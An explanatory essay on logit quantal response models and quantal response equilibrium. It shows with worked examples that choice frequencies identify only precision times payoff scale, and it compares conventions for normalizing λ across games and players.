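# Separating Payoff Scale from Choice Precision in Quantal Response Estimation

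## Noisy choice, payoffs and the precision parameter

Quantal response models describe people who usually, but not always, pick the option that is better for them. The models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, and economists use them mostly to explain experiments in which volunteers play simple games for money. Standard game theory assumes that every player takes the best available action with certainty. Real players don't, and their lapses have a pattern: expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A quantal response is a choice rule with that pattern. It gives better actions higher probability without making the best action certain. ("Quantal" is a statistician's word for responses that come in separate kinds, such as taking the bus or the car, rather than in amounts.)

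The most common version is the logit rule. Take one person choosing between two options, and write u₁ and u₂ for their payoffs, meaning what each option is worth to that person. The probability of choosing option 1 is

P₁ = exp(λu₁) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(u₁ − u₂))].

The precision λ measures how strongly choices follow payoff differences. If payoffs are in dollars, λ is measured per dollar. Suppose λ is 1 per dollar and option 1 is worth a dollar more than option 2. Then the person chooses option 1 with probability P₁ = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. At λ = 0, the person chooses each option with probability 1/2 whatever the payoffs. As λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

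| Precision λ (per dollar) | Better by $0.10 | Better by $1 | Better by $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The rule is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities: ln(P₁/P₂) = λ(u₁ − u₂). A person who picks option 1 in 73 percent of cases has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.

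The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in the 1920s, and Duncan Luce, in the 1950s, developed early models of noisy choice to explain why people judging which of two lights is brighter almost never err when the gap is wide but come close to guessing when it is narrow. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of picking a signal is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give two reasons why this rule works poorly for payoffs. It fails when payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the choice probabilities. For example, the rule gives a 67 percent chance of choosing $2 over $1, but barely more than a 50 percent chance of choosing $101 over $100. Replacing payoffs with their exponentials solves both problems, because the probabilities then depend only on payoff differences.

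The economist Daniel McFadden turned this psychology into a forecasting tool. In his best-known trial, he forecast ridership on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's logit model predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He conceded in Access Magazine that the model had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport.

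### Where the noise comes from

On one reading of the logit rule, nobody chooses at random at all. The person always takes whichever option has the higher total value at that moment, but the total includes a shock that the researcher cannot see. Option 1 wins when

u₁ + ε₁/λ > u₂ + ε₂/λ,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This is the random-utility reading, and here λ works as a divisor that shrinks the shocks. Rearranged, the condition is ε₂ − ε₁ < λ(u₁ − u₂). The choice probability is then the chance that a difference between two shocks falls below λ times the payoff difference.

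Independent shocks produce the logit rule exactly if they follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows that the difference between two such shocks follows the logistic distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Substituting λ(u₁ − u₂) for x gives the logit rule. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that the extreme-value distribution, which he calls Weibull, is the only one that produces the rule when the shocks are independent and share a distribution.

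Each shock, measured in payoff units, has a standard deviation of π/(λ√6), where π is the circle constant. This is $6.41 at λ = 0.2 per dollar, $1.28 at λ = 1 and $0.64 at λ = 2. Precision is therefore inversely proportional to the spread of the unseen shocks. In the first example, the better option is worth one dollar more, and each option's shock has a standard deviation of $1.28, so the worse option comes out ahead 27 percent of the time.

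The formula does not specify what the shocks represent. They may be errors of perception, in which case the same person could choose differently from the same options tomorrow. They may also be differences between people in risk aversion, envy or altruism. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) lists both possibilities. McFadden notes that the two are formally equivalent, because one person who draws new tastes for each choice produces the same frequencies as a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes. If 73 percent of a canteen's customers take the soup, that figure alone does not show whether each customer's choice varies from day to day or each has a fixed preference. A low λ fitted to pooled data is therefore weak evidence that any one person chooses imprecisely.

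Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a quantal response model of a game can reproduce any pattern of behavior unless the shocks are assumed to be independent and identically distributed. For example, suppose option 1 has a payoff of 1 and option 2 has a payoff of 2. Option 2 gets no shock, while option 1 gets a shock of +2 nine times out of ten and a large negative shock otherwise, so that its average shock is zero. The worse option is then chosen 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work normally assumes independent, identical shocks, which exclude such cases because options with equal payoffs must then be equally likely and the better option must always be more likely. That reply seems right, but it means that the testable content of these models comes from assumptions about noise, which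 nobody observes directly.

### When the other player is noisy too

In a game, the payoff from an action depends on what the other players do, so the logit rule uses expected payoffs, which are averages over the others' possible actions weighted by their probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities at which every player makes a quantal, or noisy, response to the others' actual probabilities. It is a fixed point, meaning that computing expected payoffs from these probabilities and putting them into the choice rule gives the same probabilities back.

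Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had the idea after running an experiment in which two players took turns either grabbing the larger of two growing piles of money or passing. Theory predicted an immediate grab, but "everything happened," Palfrey recalls in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*. Their first model of the data assumed that slips were equally likely whatever they cost. As they were finishing that paper, they saw that the chance of a slip ought to depend on its cost. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defined QRE, proved that one always exists, and showed that play in the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. Nash equilibrium is the standard solution, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

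A small game from Goeree and colleagues shows what the equilibrium part adds. Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, with a large prize of 10 for Row at Top and Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Column plays Right 90 percent of the time, which leaves Row indifferent, and Row plays Top half the time. Oddly, Row's large prize has no effect on Row's own equilibrium behavior. In the laboratory, however, Row players choose Top clearly more than half the time.

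Suppose both players follow the logit rule with λ = 1 per unit of payoff. Solving the two equations together gives Top about 89 percent of the time and Right about 69 percent. Row would be indifferent between Top and Bottom if Column played Right 90 percent of the time. Because Column's noise lowers that to 69 percent, Top is worth 2.1 more to Row than Bottom, so Row usually plays Top. This makes Right worth 0.8 more to Column than Left, and under the logit rule Column then plays Right 69 percent of the time.

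Raising Column's precision to 5 increases the probability of Right to 83 percent, shrinks Row's advantage from Top to 0.67, and lowers the probability that Row plays Top to 66 percent. Row's choices now look much more random, even though Row's payoffs and precision have not changed. How random a player appears also depends on the opponents, so an analyst has to calculate the expected payoffs before interpreting that randomness.

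The feedback can also push play far in one direction. In a pricing experiment by Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and colleagues describe, two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160, and the lower-priced seller sold more. Undercutting is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. When the higher-priced seller still sold 80 percent as much as the other, prices averaged 121. Some upward noise in one seller's price makes a higher price more profitable for the other, which in turn makes a higher price more profitable for the first. With a λ that the experimenters had estimated from a different experiment, the logit QRE has an average price of 128. When the higher-priced seller sold only 20 percent as much, the model gave 78 and actual prices averaged just under 70. Those are good predictions for a borrowed λ, although Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general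 reason to expect a λ from one experiment to suit another with different subjects and payment rules.

### Two uses of the same equation

Researchers use the logit rule for two jobs, and they need different things for each.

Suppose an experimenter has set the payments and wants to know how noisy the players' choices are. If payoffs equal the money paid, the payoff differences are known, the choice frequencies are in the data, and λ is the only unknown. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. McKelvey and Palfrey did this for a range of earlier experiments.

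An observer outside the laboratory sees people's choices and wants to infer their payoffs. Auction records, for example, show the bids but not what the item was worth to each bidder. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers an agent's goals from its behavior. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) tested this kind of inference on games that people had played repeatedly for known payoffs, hiding one payoff at a time and inferring it from the frequencies of play. Under the logit rule, dividing the log-odds of the player's two actions by λ gives the difference in expected payoff, which can then be solved for the hidden payoff.

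Suppose Row's payoff of 10 in the game above is hidden. Row plays Top 89 percent of the time, so the log-odds are 2.13. With λ = 1, Top must be worth 2.13 more than Bottom, which gives a missing payoff of 10. An observer who believed that λ was 2 would infer 6.6 from the same choices, and one who believed it was 0.5 would infer 16.8. The procedure therefore needs a value of λ from another source. Noti used 1.05, the value that best fitted the same set of games with all their payoffs known, so inferring the hidden payoffs depended on an earlier estimate that had used them.

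With that help, the method did fairly well. Estimates from QRE and three other models of imperfect play included some large errors but were more accurate than estimates that assumed Nash equilibrium. The noisy model is not always more accurate, however. Bajari and Hortaçsu ran a similar check on auction experiments. They estimated bidders' values from their bids under four models, including quantal response, and compared the estimates with the values the experimenters had assigned. A slightly modified version of the standard model, with risk-neutral bidders who optimize, recovered the values quite well.

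Two terms from statistics describe the observer's difficulty. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. A receipt might list a bag of apples at $6 but give neither the weight nor the price per kilo. The product of weight and price per kilo is then identified, but the weight is not, and more receipts for the same bag would not help because they would show only the same total. A shopkeeper who wanted a number for the weight could assume a price of $1 per kilo and record "6 kilos". The assumed price is a normalization, a value fixed by convention because the data cannot determine it. This does no harm as long as everyone remembers that the 6 depends on the assumed price. Comparing it with the "6 kilos" recorded in the same way by a shop that charges more would be misleading, because that shop's bag weighs less.

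Analysts of choice data routinely set the scale of the noise to 1 and report payoffs in whatever units result. Bierlaire cautions that the data's failure to identify the scale "does not mean that it does not exist."

An experimenter who equates payoffs with money chooses the unit, such as dollars rather than cents, by convention. The experimenter also assumes that the player values the tenth dollar as much as the first and does not care what the opponent earns. These assumptions about people may be false, in which case the estimate of λ absorbs some of the error.

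Suppose someone picks one option 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, and we don't know what either is worth to them. The log-odds are about 0.2, which could come from a payoff difference of $1 with a precision of 0.2 per dollar, or from a difference of 20 cents with a precision of 1 per dollar. We therefore can't tell from these percentages alone whether the player cares little about the outcome or chooses carelessly.

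## Why choices reveal only precision multiplied by payoff scale

The same ambiguity arises for any choice frequencies. Under the logit rule, the log-odds equal λ(u₁ − u₂). Multiply both payoffs by a positive number c and divide the precision by the same number. The log-odds become

(λ/c)(cu₁ − cu₂) = λ(u₁ − u₂),

which is what they were before. The log-odds fix the choice probabilities, so those don't change either. With three or more options, the same cancellation happens for every pair.

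If c is 100, this may just be a switch from dollars to cents, since a precision of 1 for each dollar is a precision of 0.01 for each cent. But the equation also applies to two people who differ in that one cares little about the outcome and the other chooses carelessly. Their choice frequencies would be the same, so observing more of their choices would not help distinguish them.

Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because only payoff differences matter. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the same is true of Boltzmann policies in inverse reinforcement learning. Games allow slightly more freedom. An analyst can add one number to all of Row's payoffs in the Left column and a different number to all of Row's payoffs in the Right column, because Row has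 no influence over which column is played.

None of this depends on the logit formula. On the random-utility reading, a person takes option 1 when u₁ + ε₁/λ > u₂ + ε₂/λ. Multiplying both sides by c gives

cu₁ + ε₁/(λ/c) > cu₂ + ε₂/(λ/c),

and an inequality survives multiplication by a positive number. The rescaled person therefore makes the same choice on every single occasion, whatever distribution the shocks follow. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, have to fix a zero point and a scale for payoffs even where the analyst does not know that distribution.

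The same result holds in games. Row's expected payoff from an action is a weighted average of Row's payoffs, so multiplying them all by c multiplies the expected payoff by c, whatever Column does. Dividing Row's λ by c then leaves Row's response to every possible strategy of Column unchanged, so the game has the same set of quantal response equilibria as before.

Multiplying the payoffs while holding λ fixed changes the equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, call this problematic. In standard utility theory, utilities multiplied by a positive constant represent the same preferences, yet here they lead to different predictions. The problem goes away if λ has a unit and the analyst converts it along with the payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown add that QRE still makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake.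 That claim about behavior requires an invariance assumption, namely that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change.

### What the frequencies settle

| Quantity | Do unlimited choice data determine it? |
|---|---|
| λ times the difference in expected payoff between two actions | Yes, it equals the log-odds |
| Which of two actions has the higher expected payoff | Yes, if λ is positive |
| Ratio of one expected-payoff difference to another | Yes, unless the second difference or λ is zero |
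| Size of a payoff difference | No |
| λ | No |
| Zero point of the payoffs | No |

The condition that λ is positive matters because reversing the signs of λ and all the payoffs also leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who usually picks the soup could like it and have a positive precision, or dislike it and have a negative one. The choices don't rule out the second possibility, although nobody takes it seriously.

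Estimating ratios of payoff differences requires at least three actions, or several decisions by the same person at the same λ. Suppose a canteen customer takes the soup 60 percent of the time, the salad 30 percent and the sandwich 10 percent. The log-odds are ln 2, or 0.69, for soup against salad and ln 3, or 1.10, for salad against sandwich. Dividing the second by the first cancels λ, so the payoff gain from sandwich to salad is about 1.6 times the gain from salad to soup, for any positive λ.

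In a game, choice frequencies determine λ times the differences in expected payoffs, but not the payoffs in individual cells. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) fixes λ at 1, so the scale problem does not arise. It still finds that infinitely many payoff matrices can produce the same play, because a zero-sum game with m actions for one player and n for the other has mn payoffs but only m + n − 2 equations. With six actions each, that is 36 unknowns and ten equations. An analyst can make up for the missing equations by assuming some structure for the payoffs, for instance that they depend on two or three features of the outcome. Such an assumption does not solve the scale problem if it still allows all the payoffs to grow or shrink by the same factor.

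### A game with the same play at different precisions

Row picks Up or Down and Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Write p for the probability of Up and q for the probability of Left. Up is worth 3q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q, a difference of 4q − 1. Left is worth 1 − p to Column and Right is worth p, a difference of 1 − 2p. If both players have the same precision, the equilibrium solves

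ln[p/(1 − p)] = λ(4q − 1)

ln[q/(1 − q)] = λ(1 − 2p).

At λ = 2 the solution is p = 0.668 and q = 0.338, which we can check from the payoff differences. For Row, Up is worth about 0.351 more than Down, so the log-odds of Up are 0.701 and its probability is 0.668. For Column, Left is worth about 0.337 less than Right, so the log-odds of Left are −0.674 and its probability is 0.338.

The next table changes the payoffs and the precisions, with "×10" meaning that every payoff of that player is ten times as large.

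| Row's payoffs | Row's λ | Column's payoffs | Column's λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as above | 2 | as above | 2 | 0.668 | 0.338 |
| ×10 | 0.2 | ×10 | 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.338 |
| ×10 | 0.2 | as above | 2 | 0.668 | 0.338 |
| ×2 | 2 | ×2 | 2 | 0.618 | 0.280 |
| as above | 4 | as above | 4 | 0.618 | 0.280 |

The first three lines describe very different players but predict identical behavior. The last two lines also predict the same behavior as each other, because doubling everyone's payoffs has the same effect as doubling everyone's precision.

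When the stakes double, Row plays the better action, Up, less often, at 62 percent instead of 67. As in the matching game of the previous section, this happens because the opponent's play changes. Column now plays Right 72 percent of the time instead of 66, which cuts Up's advantage for Row from 0.351 to 0.241, even though the second figure is measured in the doubled payoffs. Both players are moving toward the Nash equilibrium, where Row plays Up 50 percent of the time and Column plays Right 75 percent of the time.

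### How the problem shows up in an estimate

Suppose an analyst observes 100 choices between two options, 73 of them for option 1, and tries to estimate both λ and the payoff difference Δ = u₁ − u₂. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed choices are under given values, is

73 ln P + 27 ln(1 − P), with P = 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)).

The log-likelihood depends on λ and Δ only through their product, λΔ. It is highest when P is 0.73, which requires λΔ = 0.995. A whole curve of values meets that condition, including λ = 1 with Δ = 0.995, λ = 2 with Δ = 0.50, and λ = 0.1 with Δ = 9.95. The log-likelihood therefore has a level ridge along this curve instead of a single peak. A program that searches for the maximum will stop somewhere on the ridge, usually at a point that depends on where it started.

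Statisticians can detect that λ and Δ are not separately identified by using the information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. For n choices, its rows are (Δ², λΔ) and (λΔ, λ²), all multiplied by nP(1 − P). Standard errors come from the inverse of this matrix, but the matrix is singular because its determinant is proportional to Δ²λ² − (λΔ)², which is zero. The log-likelihood is flat in the direction where λ rises by a small percentage and Δ falls by the same percentage.

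The sample size n only multiplies the matrix, so the matrix stays singular however large n is. More data sharpen the estimate of the product, which makes the ridge narrower and steeper on both sides but no shorter. The standard error of the product is 1/√(nP(1 − P)), or about 0.23 with 100 choices and 0.023 with 10,000.

The ridge can be hard to notice in practice because software that penalizes large values, or keeps λ between fixed bounds, will often return a single estimate. The penalty or the bounds then determine which point on the ridge is returned.

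Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend looking beyond the best-fitting parameter values because those values don't show how far a parameter could move before the predictions got much worse. They use Bayesian methods, which combine a prior distribution (what the analyst believed beforehand) with the data to give a posterior distribution over all parameter values. This works well when payoffs are known. When both λ and Δ are unknown, the posterior shows the ridge, but the prior determines which part of it gets the most weight.

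Suppose an analyst learns from unlimited data that λΔ is exactly 2. Before seeing the data, the analyst thought that λ and Δ were each around 1, with a 95 percent range from 0.14 to 7.1 for each. (ln λ and ln Δ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.) The posterior median of λ is 1.41, with a 95 percent range from 0.35 to 5.7, and more choices of this kind will not narrow that range. A second analyst has the same prior for λ but is nearly sure that Δ is close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for ln Δ. From the same data, this analyst gets a median λ of 1.99 and a 95 percent range from 1.6 to 2.4.

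Nearly all of the precision in the second estimate of λ comes from the belief about Δ. Even the first analyst's posterior differs from the prior, because the data ruled out every combination away from the ridge. A difference between prior and posterior therefore doesn't prove that the data identify λ. A better test is to change the prior for Δ and see whether the estimate of λ changes too.

### Games in which several players' payoffs are unknown

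Under the logit rule, Row's log-odds depend on Row's payoffs, Row's precision and Column's behavior. Column's payoffs affect Row only through that behavior, which the analyst observes. Each player therefore has a separate set of equations and a separate free scale, as in the third line of the table above. With five players whose payoffs are all unknown and unrelated, the analyst has five scales to fix.

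Knowing most of the payoffs doesn't necessarily help. In the matching game of the previous section, only Row's payoff of 10 was hidden. Noti's formula for a missing payoff gives, for the equilibrium play in that game,

missing payoff ≈ 3.2 + 6.8/λ.

The 3.2 is the value that would make Row indifferent, and the second term accounts for Row's tendency to play Top. The missing payoff is no longer proportional to 1/λ, because the known payoffs set a unit. But we still have only one equation for two unknowns from Row's choices, so the ridge has a different shape and still contains many pairs of values that fit equally well. Column's payoffs were all known in that game, so dividing Column's log-odds of 0.8 by the payoff difference of 0.8 gives a λ of 1 for Column. If Row has the same λ, the missing payoff is 10. Noti's use of a single λ for both players depends on a similar assumption.

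Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, tie the players' payoffs together more tightly. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer in these games. They assume that each player maximizes expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness, equal to 1/η times the entropy of the player's strategy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. This gives exactly the logit rule with precision η, which they treat as known.

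Write Q(a,b) for Row's payoff when Row plays a and Column plays b, so that Column's payoff is −Q(a,b). Let p(a) and q(b) be the probabilities with which they play these actions. Comparing each action with action 1, Liao and colleagues obtain

Σ_b [Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] q(b) = (1/η) ln[p(a)/p(1)] for each of Row's other actions a,

Σ_a [Q(a,b) − Q(a,1)] p(a) = −(1/η) ln[q(b)/q(1)] for each of Column's other actions b.

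These are the log-odds equations again, divided by the precision. The observer knows the probabilities, so these m + n − 2 equations are linear in the payoffs. Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns from mn to d by assuming that the payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features of the outcome, with unknown weights θ₁, …, θ_d. They prove that the weights are identified exactly when the equations have rank d, meaning that d of them are independent.

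Their simulations show both cases. In one game, Row had four actions, Column had six, there were two weights and η was 0.5. The errors in the estimated weights shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the sample size N rose from a thousand to a million. In another game, with six actions each and six weights, the ten equations were not independent enough. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones even with a million observations, although the play they implied did converge to the true play. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only payoffs that reproduce the players' responses, whether or not they are the true payoffs.

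The rank condition concerns the weights for a given η. If the assumed η is half the true one, every estimated weight is twice its true value, and the fit is just as good. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, state this ambiguity for zero-sum games and measure its consequences. In their simulations, the true temperature (1/λ) was 2 and the true weight vector had length 1. With 10,000 observations, an estimator using the correct temperature missed the true weights by an average distance of 0.14. The distance was 0.50 with an assumed temperature of 1 and 1.04 with an assumed temperature of 4. Halving a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1, so nearly all of the extra error came from scale.

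Virk and colleagues' own method, whose average error was 0.12, needs the length of the weight vector instead of the temperature. They prove that when the length is known, the observed play identifies both the weights and the temperature if and only if the equations have rank d and play is not uniform. If both players choose all their actions equally often, payoffs of zero fit at any temperature. When they gave the method a wrong length, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate. The method is useful, but the analyst must still supply an unknown, and it is hard to see why the overall size of somebody's payoffs would be easier to know than the precision of their choices.

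### Two unknown precisions in a zero-sum game

Liao et al. and Virk et al. both give the two players the same precision. Real opponents may differ in precision, and this can affect their play in ways we can detect. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the prize depends on the winning throw but the rules are the same for both players. In equilibrium, the players' strategies are identical if they are equally precise and differ if one is more precise. No rescaling of the payoffs can reproduce that difference.

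This suggests that play in a zero-sum game can reveal the ratio of the two precisions. The following argument is an original extension of Liao and colleagues' equations and does not appear in their paper. Let x = 1/λ_R be Row's inverse precision and y = 1/λ_C be Column's. Treat both as unknown and move everything to the left-hand side:

Σ_b [Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] q(b) − x ln[p(a)/p(1)] = 0 for each a other than 1,

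Σ_a [Q(a,b) − Q(a,1)] p(a) + y ln[q(b)/q(1)] = 0 for each b other than 1.

The system now has d + 2 unknowns, which are the d weights plus x and y. Every term contains exactly one unknown and every right-hand side is zero, so the system is homogeneous, and multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution. Data therefore cannot identify the common scale of the payoffs and the inverse precisions, however many actions the players have and however much data there are.

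The true values are a solution and are not all zero, so the rank can be at most d + 1. If it equals d + 1, all solutions are multiples of a single one, and every quantity that rescaling leaves unchanged is identified, including the ratios of the weights and the ratio x/y. This requires at least d + 1 equations, so d can be at most m + n − 3. Liao and colleagues' first game has eight equations for four unknowns and needs a rank of only three, but whether enough of the equations are independent depends on the features. Each player must also depart from uniform play. If Row chooses every action equally often, all of Row's logarithms are zero, x drops out of the equations, and Row's precision could be anything.

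Even when the weights are not identified, the ratio of the precisions is identified if x/y is the same in every solution with positive x and y.

A zero-sum version of the earlier game gives a numerical example. Row receives 3θ at Up and Left, θ at Down and Right, and nothing otherwise, and Column loses whatever Row receives. The observer knows that one prize is three times the other but doesn't know θ. Suppose Row plays Up with probability p = 0.587 and Column plays Left with probability q = 0.338. The log-odds are then 0.35 for Up and −0.67 for Left. The payoff differences are θ(4q − 1) = 0.35θ for Row and θ(1 − 4p) = −1.35θ for Column. Dividing each player's log-odds by the coefficient on θ gives λ_R θ = 1 and λ_C θ = 0.5, so Row is twice as precise as Column. The precisions are 1 and 0.5 per dollar if θ is $1, but 0.1 and 0.05 per dollar if θ is $10.

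The result depends on knowing that the prize ratio is three to one. Without that knowledge, there are two equations for four unknowns, and the precisions could be equal. For example, setting λ = 1 for both players, with prizes of 1.21 and 0.09, gives the same equilibrium.

The inference that the players differ in precision depends at least as much on the game being zero-sum in their own payoffs. An experimenter can ensure that Column loses every dollar Row wins, but not that Column minds losing it as much as Row enjoys winning it. If Column minds only half as much, the same frequencies arise from two players with equal precision.

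## Choosing a unit and comparing precision across games and players

Many pairs of precision (λ) and payoff scale fit the same choice data equally well, so researchers who publish an estimate of λ must choose one pair by convention. Four conventions are common, and the same choices can give a λ of 0.004 under one and 2 under another.

A volunteer chooses many times among three options that pay $8, $6 and $3. She takes the $8 option 63.1 percent of the time, the $6 option 28.4 percent and the $3 option 8.5 percent. Her log-odds are 0.8 for $8 against $6 and 1.2 for $6 against $3, and her choices determine only these two numbers. The table shows them in each convention.

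| Convention | λ | $8 minus $6 | $6 minus $3 | $8 minus $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs equal money, in dollars | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Payoffs equal money, in cents | 0.004 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of each shock fixed at 1 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| Gap between $8 and $6 fixed at 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Payoff range fixed at 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

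Moving from one row to another multiplies all the payoff differences by some number and divides λ by the same number, so the log-odds don't change, apart from rounding.

### Money, noise or one payoff difference as the unit

If payoffs equal money, an estimate of 0.4 per dollar means that each extra dollar in favor of an option raises its log-odds by 0.4. This unit suits laboratory experiments, where the experimenter knows every payment, and others can test the estimate's predictions with different payments.

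Measuring precision per dollar of a player's own earnings misleads when players care about more than those earnings. Suppose one option gives a player $6 and her opponent $1, while the other gives her $5 and the opponent $4. If she values each of the opponent's dollars at 25 cents, the options are worth $6.25 and $6.00 to her. With a true precision of 2 per dollar, her log-odds of choosing the first option are 0.5. An analyst who counts only the player's own earnings would use a gap of $1 instead of 25 cents, and so report a λ of 0.5. In a game where her choice doesn't affect the opponent, the same analyst would report a λ of 2, making her seem four times as precise.

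Fixing λ at 1, the usual convention for choice data, expresses payoffs in log-odds. This works for estimating the relative values of the options or forecasting choices by the same people in the same conditions. The unit doesn't affect the ratios between payoff gaps, so in every row of the table the gap between $6 and $3 is 1.5 times the gap between $8 and $6. Some authors fix the standard deviation of the shocks instead, which makes all the payoffs 22 percent smaller, so readers need to check which convention an author used.

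Comparing estimated payoffs between data sets can be misleading. If a second volunteer has the same tastes as the first but twice as much noise, all her estimated payoff differences are half as large, so she appears to care less about everything.

Fixing one payoff difference at 1 makes that difference the unit. This works even where no money is involved. In a canteen, for example, the unit could be the gain from having soup instead of salad. The analyst has to know which option is better, and the gap must not be close to zero. Suppose the log-odds for the reference pair are 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. Another gap, with log-odds of 1.2, is then estimated at 12 units. But the 95 percent range for the reference pair runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. At the top of that range the estimate for the other gap falls to 4 units, and at the bottom it has the wrong sign.

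When options have prices, a dollar can serve as the reference difference. Suppose commuters' log-odds of taking a route fall by 0.4 for each extra dollar of fare and by 0.06 for each extra minute. Dividing both figures by 0.4 fixes the money coefficient at 1, so a minute is worth 15 cents and λ is 0.4 per dollar. This approach assumes less than equating payoffs with money, because it lets commuters care about time too, but it still assumes that every dollar counts the same. Many games have no prices, but an experimenter can add a money anchor, which is a known payment attached to one option.

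### Dividing by the payoff range

Fixing the payoff range at 1 means dividing every payoff by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. λ then has no unit, so its value, 2 in the example, is the same whether payoffs are in dollars, cents or yen. This makes it tempting to compare λ between games.

The unit disappears, but anyone who then treats the normalized number as a fixed trait of a person makes a strong assumption about noise. Write κ for the normalized precision and R for the range in dollars. Then λ = κ/R, and the standard deviation of each shock is

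πR/(κ√6).

If κ is the same across games, the standard deviation of the shocks grows in proportion to the payoff range. With κ = 2, it is $3.21 when the range is $5 and $32.06 when the range is $50.

Suppose the experimenter multiplies the three payments by ten, to $80, $60 and $30. The volunteer will still take the best option 63 percent of the time if κ stays at 2, but more than 99.9 percent of the time if λ stays at 0.4 per dollar. With only two options and guaranteed payments, the range is the gap between them. A constant κ would then make her as likely to choose the smaller payment when the gap is a hundred dollars as when it is one cent, which is hard to believe.

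The range also depends on outcomes that hardly affect choices. If we add to the original three options a fourth that costs the volunteer $42, she will practically never choose it at a precision of 0.4 per dollar, and her other choices will stay the same. But the range grows from $5 to $50, so her normalized precision rises from 2 to 20.

In games, an analyst also has to choose whether to calculate the range from the largest and smallest numbers in the payoff table or from the best and worst expected payoffs given how the opponent plays. The two ranges can differ a great deal. In the matching game where Row could win 10, the payoffs in Row's table span 9 units, but Row's two expected payoffs at the equilibrium with λ = 1 differ by only 2.1.

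### Pooling different games

A raw λ is measured per unit of payoff, in whatever units the researchers used in the payoff table. A recent experiment on the centipede game, the grab-or-pass game that gave McKelvey and Palfrey the idea for QRE, shows how much this matters. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 people play six versions of the game from three families. Payoffs grow by fixed steps in the linear family and double at each pass in the exponential family. In the constant family, the two players' total stays fixed.

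Hu and colleagues first defined the three families in small, convenient numbers. For the experiment, they multiplied the linear payoffs by 100 and added 50, multiplied the exponential payoffs by 4, and multiplied the constant payoffs by 250. They wanted to avoid decimals, keep expected earnings similar across games, and make the estimates of λ comparable across the families. Their estimates ranged from 0.013 to 0.021 per point, depending on the model and on how players entered their choices.

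Suppose the true λ was 0.015 per point in every family. In the original numbers, λ would have been 1.5 in the linear games, 0.06 in the exponential games and 3.75 in the constant games. The added 50 has no effect because only payoff differences matter. Someone who ranked these figures would conclude that people were over sixty times as precise in the constant games as in the exponential ones.

A point was worth 2 cents in every game, so multiplying the payoffs changed the real stakes as well as the point values. The fixed exchange rate alone would have given λ a common unit, but the rescaling also made the stakes similar across game families. Without it, some payoff differences in the linear games would have been 2 cents or less, and comparing families would have required assuming that precision is the same for trivial sums as for larger ones.

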